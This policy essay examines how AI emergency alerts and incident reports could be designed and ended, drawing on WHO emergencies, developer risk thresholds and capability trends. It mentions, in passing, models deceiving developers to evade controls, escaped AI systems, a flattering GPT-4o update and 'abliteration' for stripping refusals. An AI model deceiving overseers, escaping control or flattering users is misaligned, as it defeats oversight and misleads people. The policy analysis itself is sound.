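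Institutions could respond to some AI disasters under their existing powers. The UN Security Council could call one a threat to international peace, as it did with Ebola in September 2014, though any of its five permanent members could veto the resolution. WHO could declare a PHEIC over a disease engineered with the help of AI, because the IHR cover diseases whatever their source. But that emergency would be about the disease, so WHO could end it once the outbreak was under control, even if the AI model used to engineer it was still available.

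### Incident reports

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets no fixed reporting deadline for general-purpose models, but a voluntary code of practice sets one for each kind of harm.

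| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | An annual report by that office |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |

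California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes the loss of control or theft of a model, if death or injury results. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

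None of these reports is a public alarm. California exempts them from its public records law, so residents may learn of an incident only months later, and not which company was involved. This secrecy protects sensitive details and keeps the public from growing tired of the reports. The officials who read them could still grow tired of them, especially if developers report many minor events as a precaution. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was happening, because they could not compare the reports with what followed.

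An incident report also has a natural end. Under the European code, a developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A case could stay open for a long time if investigators could not find the cause, but everyone involved would know what was needed to close it.

The AI Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU. The alert must give reasons and can lead the Commission to investigate. The Act sets no expiry date for such an alert, but this matters less than it would for a PHEIC because the alert goes to officials, who then decide how to respond.

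### Risk levels that developers set

Anthropic first used its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established this. Anthropic presented the step as precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

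OpenAI did much the same two months later, in July 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, has a "High" capability level, which it first applied in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent. It again did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model treated as High in cybersecurity.

This kind of caution makes a level easier to raise than to lower. A company can raise it because the evidence is uncertain, but would need fairly convincing evidence of the model's safety to lower it. By the time testers had gathered it, the company would probably have released a more capable model. Neither company seems to have removed its level from a model that had triggered it. Smaller models can fall below the level, though. In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under the less demanding ASL-2,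 after it had begun using ASL-3 for larger models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections. These include automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls. The company also plans to apply protections at least as strong to the risk that a well-funded team could use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic may change the specific measures but promises to keep them at least as robust. That is sensible if the danger lasts, but because the protections are meant to be permanent, outsiders can't tell from their continued use whether the danger is growing or shrinking.

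A threshold can keep its name while the commitments attached to it change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In February, after more than two years' experience with the policy, the company announced a rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

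A company can therefore end a warning by changing its own rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and dropped its "medium" level. It had rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, and that rating lapsed although the model had not become less persuasive. WHO cannot change the definition of a PHEIC this way, because only its member states can amend the IHR.

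The European Union has a public risk level with a clearer way to remove it. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission must publish and update a list of these models. It can also designate a model on its own initiative. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, though the law doesn't guarantee that it will agree.

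### A threshold based on the speed of progress

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how fast AI is improving, so it could in principle stop being met. The company will consider AI research past a critical point if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second test requires progress at twice the expected rate, and at twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and that the trend will accelerate progress further.

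Anthropic defines "double" by how much progress a year brings. If the effective computing power behind AI grows ninefold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double speed, as much as in two normal years. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress, which also depends on other inputs such as computing power.

Progress may already be close to this threshold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. We cannot tell from these estimates whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy compares progress with a specific baseline and also requires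 a judgement about the future trend.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative because publishing it could help competitors. METR could still share its overall conclusions about risk. But if Anthropic declared that it had passed the threshold and later that progress had slowed, people would have to trust the company and its reviewers both times, whereas anyone who doubts a decision about polio can look up the number of cases.

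### Proposed scales and warning systems

A severity scale for AI incidents could follow the one used for nuclear accidents. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0 to 7, and each level represents an event roughly ten times as severe as the level below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7. Officials may revise a rating as they learn more, as they did for Fukushima, but they don't lower it when the danger has passed. A rating records how severe an event was, so it doesn't need to be ended, and it doesn't show whether people near the plant are safe today. A similar AI scale could make incidents easier to compare without creating an alert that lasts for years.

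In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed an early warning system in which anyone who discovers a dangerous capability in an AI model would tell a government coordinator, who would alert people able to prepare defences. They adapted this from how security researchers report software flaws, a process that usually ends when the manufacturer issues a fix and publishes the details. A dangerous AI capability may have no single manufacturer who can fix it, so it is harder to know when a warning about one is no longer needed.

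Some AI alerts would be harder to end than others, depending on the threat. In a 2024 paper on whether the US government was prepared for AI emergencies, Akash Wasil and colleagues considered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Officials could end an alert about an escaped AI system once they had found and stopped every copy. They could end one about a wave of cyberattacks once organisations had fixed the weaknesses that attackers were using. But if AI had made it permanently easier to build a biological weapon, there might be no clear point at which to end the alert.

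### Why an AI alert might not end

A warning about a dangerous model could stay in force for years if the model's weights have been published, because nobody can recall them. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights and later finds that the model is dangerous, it can delete its own copy but not everyone else's. Stolen weights pose the same problem. Users can also remove safeguards from a model they control. One method, known as "abliteration", suppresses the part of the model's internal activity that leads it to refuse requests. The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk while defending the benefits of open models for research and safety.

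Capabilities also spread as other developers learn to build systems that can do the same things, without copying a model. An alert about one company's model may then have to cover ten companies' models. By then, withdrawing the original model would barely reduce the danger.

Developers have defined their thresholds to account for this spread. OpenAI's High level in biology depends on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic says a suitable comparison would be, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the companies compared each new model with its current rivals, a dangerous model might seem to add nothing because several others were just as dangerous, and the alert would lapse when the danger was most widespread. A fixed comparison avoids this mistake but makes the alert more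 likely to be permanent.

A third reason is that new models soon pass a fixed threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this could happen. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, which mostly involve software, and that figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

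Two years contain 24 / 3.6, or about 6.7, doublings. That would make the time horizon about 100 times longer, or roughly 2,700 hours, which is about 16 months of full-time work. This is arithmetic, not a forecast, because nothing guarantees that the trend will continue. The same arithmetic gives the time until models pass any particular threshold:

months = 3.6 × log₂(threshold in hours / 27)

| Threshold | Months until models pass it |
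| --- | --- |
| 100 hours | 7 |
| 270 hours | 12 |
| 1,000 hours | 19 |
| 2,000 hours, about a working year | 22 |

So a regulator could make a threshold ten times higher and keep the leading models below it for only one more year. Once those models had passed it, their successors would normally pass it too. An alert that applied to every model above the threshold would then stay on, and observers would learn almost nothing when another model triggered it.

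The trend seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known exactly, although the estimate often comes from a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a 10% change in either direction, the time horizon would be between about 67 and 170 times longer after two years. The time horizons themselves were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current doubling time, an error that large would move the dates in the table by only about four months.

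There is more doubt about whether the tests reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. The estimated length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks with easily checked answers, while real work is messier.

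If real-world ability were 33 times lower but growing just as fast, models would pass each threshold about a year and a half later. Naam also finds that the time horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Slower growth would matter more, because the delay would be longer for higher thresholds. It would give regulators more time, but a fixed threshold would still eventually cover all the leading models unless progress stopped.

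The European threshold of 10²⁵ calculations was chosen for unusual models but may come to cover ordinary ones. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model to exceed it, and by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. European law allows for this possibility by giving the Commission the power to change the threshold.

### How an AI alert could end

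Some AI dangers have a simple fix. If AI agents break into computers through a software flaw, the software's maker can fix the flaw, and the alert about it can end once most users have installed the update. The agents may later find another flaw, but that would justify a separate alert.

A developer can also withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. In the Paris declaration, developers committed to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed when asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale. Such a switch would let a small country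 protect itself from one supplier's model, but not from attackers abroad using that model or another.

Better defences could let officials end an alert even if the model is still available. A model's published weights don't improve by themselves, while defenders can keep working. A model that finds flaws in today's software may be of little use against software that newer models have already checked and repaired. Users can make an old model more capable by training it further or giving it better tools, so its age alone does not make it safe. But testers could measure whether it still gave attackers a real advantage, and officials could end the alert if it did not.

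Defences against biological weapons take longer to build than fixes for software flaws. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. But attackers may find a supplier that does not screen, and a vaccine protects people only after they have received it. Officials may therefore be able to end an AI alert about a particular software flaw within weeks, but have good reason to keep one about biological weapons in force for years.

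## How should a long-lasting AI alert be designed?

An AI alert may have to cover a danger that lasts for years, because nobody can recall a published model and some defences take a long time to build. But the alarm does not have to last as long. Experience with polio, swine flu and other warnings suggests eight rules for designing such an alert, all of which have drawbacks.

### Separate the alarm from the standing rule

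An alarm is useful for warning people about a new danger. If the danger persists, ordinary rules should replace the alarm, as WHO's standing recommendations did for COVID-19.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made this change in January 2026. CISA issues emergency directives, which order federal agencies to deal with a new threat to their computers. HSToday's *CISA retires ten emergency directives* reports that CISA closed ten of them because agencies had done the work or a standing directive now covered it. TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant* reports that the standing directive sets strict deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers already exploit.

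CISA could have done this sooner. It says the law limits emergency directives to "the shortest time possible" (The Mainstream, 2026), but the ten dated from 2019 to 2024, so the oldest had been open for at least six years.

Some AI harms have no clear beginning or end. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One of their ten cases was psychological harm to chatbot users. OpenAI had reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If such harm set off an alarm whenever it existed, the alarm would never stop, and escalation would become "meaningless". Gomez and colleagues suggest treating it as banks treat fraud losses, by agreeing on a normal level and raising the alarm when the harm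 departs from it.

Such a system can miss slow changes. If the alarm sounds only when harm rises by 50% in a month, harm that grows by 5% a month will never set it off, yet will double in about 14 months. Gomez and colleagues would therefore also sound the alarm when harm keeps rising or crosses a fixed level.

The main argument against relying on standing rules is that they may be weak or nonexistent. WHO's standing recommendations for mpox did not bring in enough money or vaccine. CISA could close its directives because it already had a binding rule to replace them, but no international body has that kind of authority over AI developers. Ending an alert with nothing to replace it would leave people unprotected.

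### Publish exit criteria with the alert

Exit criteria let outsiders judge whether an agency is renewing an alert because the danger remains or because renewing is easier than stopping. An alert about AI hacking might end after two successive tests in which no published model breaks into more than 10 of 100 test networks.

But trying to agree on a numerical threshold could delay the alert. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations. The paper adds that AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

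They propose that governments instead build abilities that would help in many different crises. In a pilot, they ranked such abilities under several decision rules, from "never makes things worse" to "insures against the worst case". Most of the rules gave similar rankings, so a government might be able to start preparing before deciding which risks to accept. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities, and at most two people rated each one. It also does not help governments decide when to end an alert.

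A simpler way to avoid the delay is to issue the alert immediately and give the agency 30 days to publish the exit criteria.

### Let alerts expire, and make each renewal harder

An expiry date forces someone to decide whether to continue an alert, but it is a weak limit if renewal is easy. WHO has kept renewing its polio recommendations long after the Assembly limit, and the US government renewed its terrorism bulletins for years. One solution is to make later renewals harder to approve. An agency head might approve the first renewal alone, an independent panel the second, and parliament any renewal after that.

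The drawback is that a stricter procedure will sometimes end an alert while the danger remains. In the earlier example, an extension by an agency that wrongly extends alerts 90% of the time raised an observer's belief in a continuing danger from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose a stricter agency wrongly renews only 30% of the time, but correctly renews only 80% of the time. Its renewal should raise the same person's estimate to 73%:

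P(danger | renewal) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 0.73

The stricter agency's renewals are more informative. But if the danger lasts all year and each decision is independent, the agency has only a 41% chance of renewing the alert all four times (0.80⁴), and a 59% chance of ending it too early.

That would be a serious loss if hospitals relied on the alert for protection. The loss would be much smaller if only the public alarm expired and a standing rule kept the protective duties in force. Until such a rule exists, renewing an alert should not become much harder.

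### Give each level its own action

Each level should call for an action that the level below does not, unlike phase 6 in 2009. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes a similar problem in international AI policy. He argues that governments keep issuing urgent declarations about AI with nothing to enforce them. In his account, the danger is real each time, unlike the false alarms in Aesop's fable, but the source can still lose credibility because people learn that nobody will act on the warnings and stop listening.

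Floridi proposes four signs that a declaration may lead to action: an end date or review, a timetable for binding rules, specific duties for named actors, and monitoring. He finds none of them in the declaration that 88 countries and organisations adopted in New Delhi in 2026. He bases his argument on the text of such declarations, not on how people responded to them. He says it would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely.

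Tying an expensive action to an alert level may make officials hesitate to raise the level. It may also lead people to suspect anyone who profits when the level rises, as happened with the vaccine contracts of 2009. And a fixed response may be wrong for the next crisis. The British think tank Chatham House (2026) recommends setting the triggers for crisis powers in advance but making their use subject to democratic accountability, which still leaves room for judgement.

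The action required at the first level should place little burden on people, since burden is the best-supported reason why they stop complying. Someone must also be able to carry it out. The Future Society (2026), a think tank, reported after an international meeting on serious AI incidents that response capacity "exists on paper only".

### Report severity, spread and confidence separately

To avoid the confusion that phase 6 caused, an AI alert could separately rate how much harm a model could do, how many people have access to it, and how sure the agency is. Gomez and colleagues would also rate whether the damage can be undone, by asking whether anyone can contain the system, regain control of it, repair the affected technology and reverse the effects on society. Nobody can contain a dangerous model once its weights have been published.

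Rating each category of harm separately can make a serious incident look moderate. In one of Gomez and colleagues' cases, users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The harm reached only level 3 out of 5 in several categories of the written severity scale, although regulators treated it as severe. The scale had no way to add the categories together.

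Busy readers may also want a single answer. The agency should therefore put a clear recommendation next to the ratings, a combination that worked well in the forecasting game described in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*

### Say what changed at each renewal

A renewal should start with a comparison, such as "the model now breaks into 25 of our test networks, down from 40". If nothing has changed, the agency can say so in one line.

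Officials who have to report a change every three months may look for one that justifies continuing the alert. The polio committee treated both low and high case numbers as reasons to renew the emergency. Using the same measurements every time would make it harder for an agency to pick only the evidence that suits it.

### Review false alarms and near misses openly

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened. Many warnings about AI concern this kind of risk.

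A fair review would judge a warning by what the agency knew at the time. The review should also cover alerts the agency considered but decided not to issue. Otherwise officials can avoid criticism by staying silent.

Near misses can be as informative as disasters. In another of Gomez and colleagues' cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was limited, but the incident met the criteria for an alert. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a plain-language companion to the study, explains that a near miss can reveal a risk that other developers or countries have not dealt with.

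Companies may share less if every near miss could lead to a public inquiry. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, warns that very broad reporting duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily, and it prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Its members would benefit from lighter duties. Gomez and colleagues instead argue for mandatory reporting, because developers are usually the first to see a hazard and have the least incentive to disclose it.

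A reasonable compromise would be to require confidential reports of a few serious kinds of near miss and later publish the lessons without naming the company. Europe's voluntary code already reduces the fear of blame. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that reporting a serious incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Keep public alarms rare

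In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses was months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*). Within months, more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). Both warnings may be correct, but a hospital manager who had read the first would gain little from the second unless it gave her something new to do.

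Security teams need frequent, detailed warnings about which flaws to fix. Most other people need a warning only when they have to act themselves, or when the danger has changed enough to matter to them as voters.

However, warnings sent to a select group may miss people who need them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, describes an agreement among leading developers to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, but says the details of how it is used are unclear. A small hospital cannot tell whether such an arrangement protects it. Secrecy also makes people suspicious, as WHO found in 2009. An agency could reduce both problems by announcing every technical alert publicly and withholding only the details that would help attackers.

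### Is too little warning the greater danger?

Some people who write about AI worry more about people failing to warn of danger than about warnings tiring the public. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, as saying that "humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist". He accepted that his warning might put some people off, but thought that someone had to give it. *Why are people so scared of causing fear* argues that panic buying and badly designed policies are minor harms compared with leaving people unaware of a threat they could act on.

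The essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* makes the argument with numbers. If a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as having to answer an alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms for each real attack. This is the cost-loss rule with a threshold of 1%.

One reader replied that the shepherd and his neighbours have different amounts at stake. The neighbours have to run up the hill, but the sheep aren't theirs, so an attack might be only ten times as bad for them as answering the alarm. They should then come only if the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. If the chance is 5%, the shepherd should raise the alarm and the neighbours should ignore it. After enough of these alarms they will stop coming, even when there is a wolf.

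A safety institute worried about catastrophe may want to warn AI companies about a 1% risk, but a company that would have to shut down its systems for a week will probably want stronger evidence. Urging the company to take the risk seriously would not make the shutdown less costly, so the institute might have more success asking for a cheaper precaution, such as checking that backups work.

So the case for frequent warnings is strong when they require little of specialists, and weaker when they require large sacrifices from the public. Yudkowsky's warning doesn't quite fit either description. He wants governments to change course rather than respond to a series of alerts, so studies of tornado warnings are a poor guide to whether he will succeed.

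### An example over 24 months

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of Heron, a fictional AI model that can break into computer networks without human help. A national cyber agency tests published models on copies of 100 ordinary organisations' networks and counts how many each model can break into.

| Time | Heron | Best published model | Situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 40 | 40 (Heron) | No known attacks |
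| Month 3 | 25 | 25 (Heron) | Organisations have fixed some flaws; six confirmed attacks |
| Month 12 | 12 | 45 | Five rival models match or exceed Heron's abilities |
| Month 24 | 4 | 30 | Models are stronger, but defences have improved faster |

A **renewable emergency** is modelled on the PHEIC. The agency declares an emergency at release and advises everyone to strengthen their defences. It reviews the emergency every three months and has no criteria for ending it.

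Under a **converting alert**, the agency warns about any published model with these abilities, and gives hospitals, power companies and other essential services 14 days to fix a list of flaws. The alert ends early if no published model can break into more than 10 networks in two successive tests. Otherwise the agency can renew it at months 3, 6 and 9, but needs more approval each time. The alert must end at month 12.

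By then, parliament has passed standing requirements for essential services to test their networks every three months against the best published model and fix any weaknesses they find. The agency issues a new alert only if the best model's score rises by at least 15 points between tests, or passes 50.

| Time and design | Security teams learn | Ministers learn | The public learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
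| Release, renewable | Heron is dangerous | There is an emergency with no stated end | Something serious has happened |
| Release, converting | Which flaws to fix, and by when | They have a year to pass permanent rules | Something serious has happened, with a review in three months |
| Month 3, renewable | The advice still applies | The emergency continues | Very little |
| Month 3, converting | Which flaws remain | The score has fallen from 40 to 25 | The danger is lower but has not gone |
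| Month 12, renewable | The advice still applies | The emergency continues | Very little |
| Month 12, converting | Regular testing is now compulsory | The alert is over, and they must enforce the new rules | The alarm has ended, but the danger has not |
| Month 24, renewable | The advice still applies | The emergency continues | Some are surprised that there still is one |
| Month 24, converting | How their own networks did in the latest test | The score has fallen from 45 to 30 in a year | Nothing, unless they look up the results |

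The two designs are about equally alarming at release. By month 12 the danger is greater than at release, but the renewable emergency has the same status as in month 3, when the danger had fallen. An alert about Heron alone would be even more misleading, because Heron's score has dropped to 12 while newer models have increased the danger.

By month 24 the renewable emergency is on its eighth renewal. After eight identical decisions (the declaration and seven renewals), Laplace's rule would have put the chance of another at 90%, so people learn little from this one. Suppose a new model had instead broken into 55 networks that month. The agency would issue its first new alert in two years under the converting design, but under the renewable emergency it could only renew again, perhaps with stronger wording.

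The converting alert has a serious weakness, though. If parliament has not passed the standing requirements by month 12, the alert ends when the danger is highest. The renewable emergency would at least keep its advice in force. The agency could be allowed to extend the alert once more, but legislators would then feel less pressure to finish. Small businesses could also suffer, because the standing requirements don't cover them and the alert that might have prompted them to act has ended.

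Some steps in this example have real counterparts. On 23 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American equivalent, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out about a week before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights.

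Developers can also reduce the danger before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

### Where AI differs from disease

In his op-ed *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby cites WHO's power to declare emergencies as part of a model for AI. He argues that governments already have the legal tools and need to agree on how to use them. Governments could copy the power to declare an emergency fairly easily, but would find it harder to reproduce the information WHO bases its decisions on.

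**AI has no agreed case count.** A laboratory can confirm a case of polio, but there is no standard definition of a case of AI harm. OpenAI counts users with certain mental health risk factors. Anthropic has counted conversations in which its model Claude might severely disempower the user, and found fewer than one in 1,000. Gomez and colleagues point out that these categories overlap only partly, so nobody can combine the figures. There are also too few recorded incidents to establish what is normal.

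Capability tests provide a partial substitute. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, so a high score doesn't mean the model could break into a well-protected company. Unlike polio cases, which measure harm that has already happened, the results measure what an attacker might do.

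**Adversaries can exploit alerts.** Criminals can use an alert that names the most dangerous model to choose which one to download, whereas a virus does not change its behaviour when WHO publishes advice. Criminals can also forge alerts. *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that on 1 November 2026, hackers used Ukraine's Air Alert app to send false warnings of radiation and street fighting in Kyiv. The developers had to suspend the app, so for a time people could not get real warnings from it either. An AI alert system needs a second channel where people can check messages, especially if it warns about hacking.

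**Companies hold much of the data.** Health officials can find polio by testing sewage, even if no patients come forward. Usually only the developer can see what users do with a closed model, and even the developer can't see most of what they do with a published one. Many AI reporting rules apply only after harm has occurred, whereas governments must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would likewise require immediate escalation when someone steals a model's weights or a model helps a user with a biological weapon, even if no one has been harmed yet.

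**AI changes faster than most diseases.** In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter gap has broadly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares an open-weight model from October with a closed one from June.

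The IHR's three-month review cycle would allow only one or two reviews between a closed model first showing a dangerous ability and an open-weight model matching it. An agency should therefore warn defenders when the closed model first shows the ability, because if it waits for the open-weight model, they will have lost those months of preparation.
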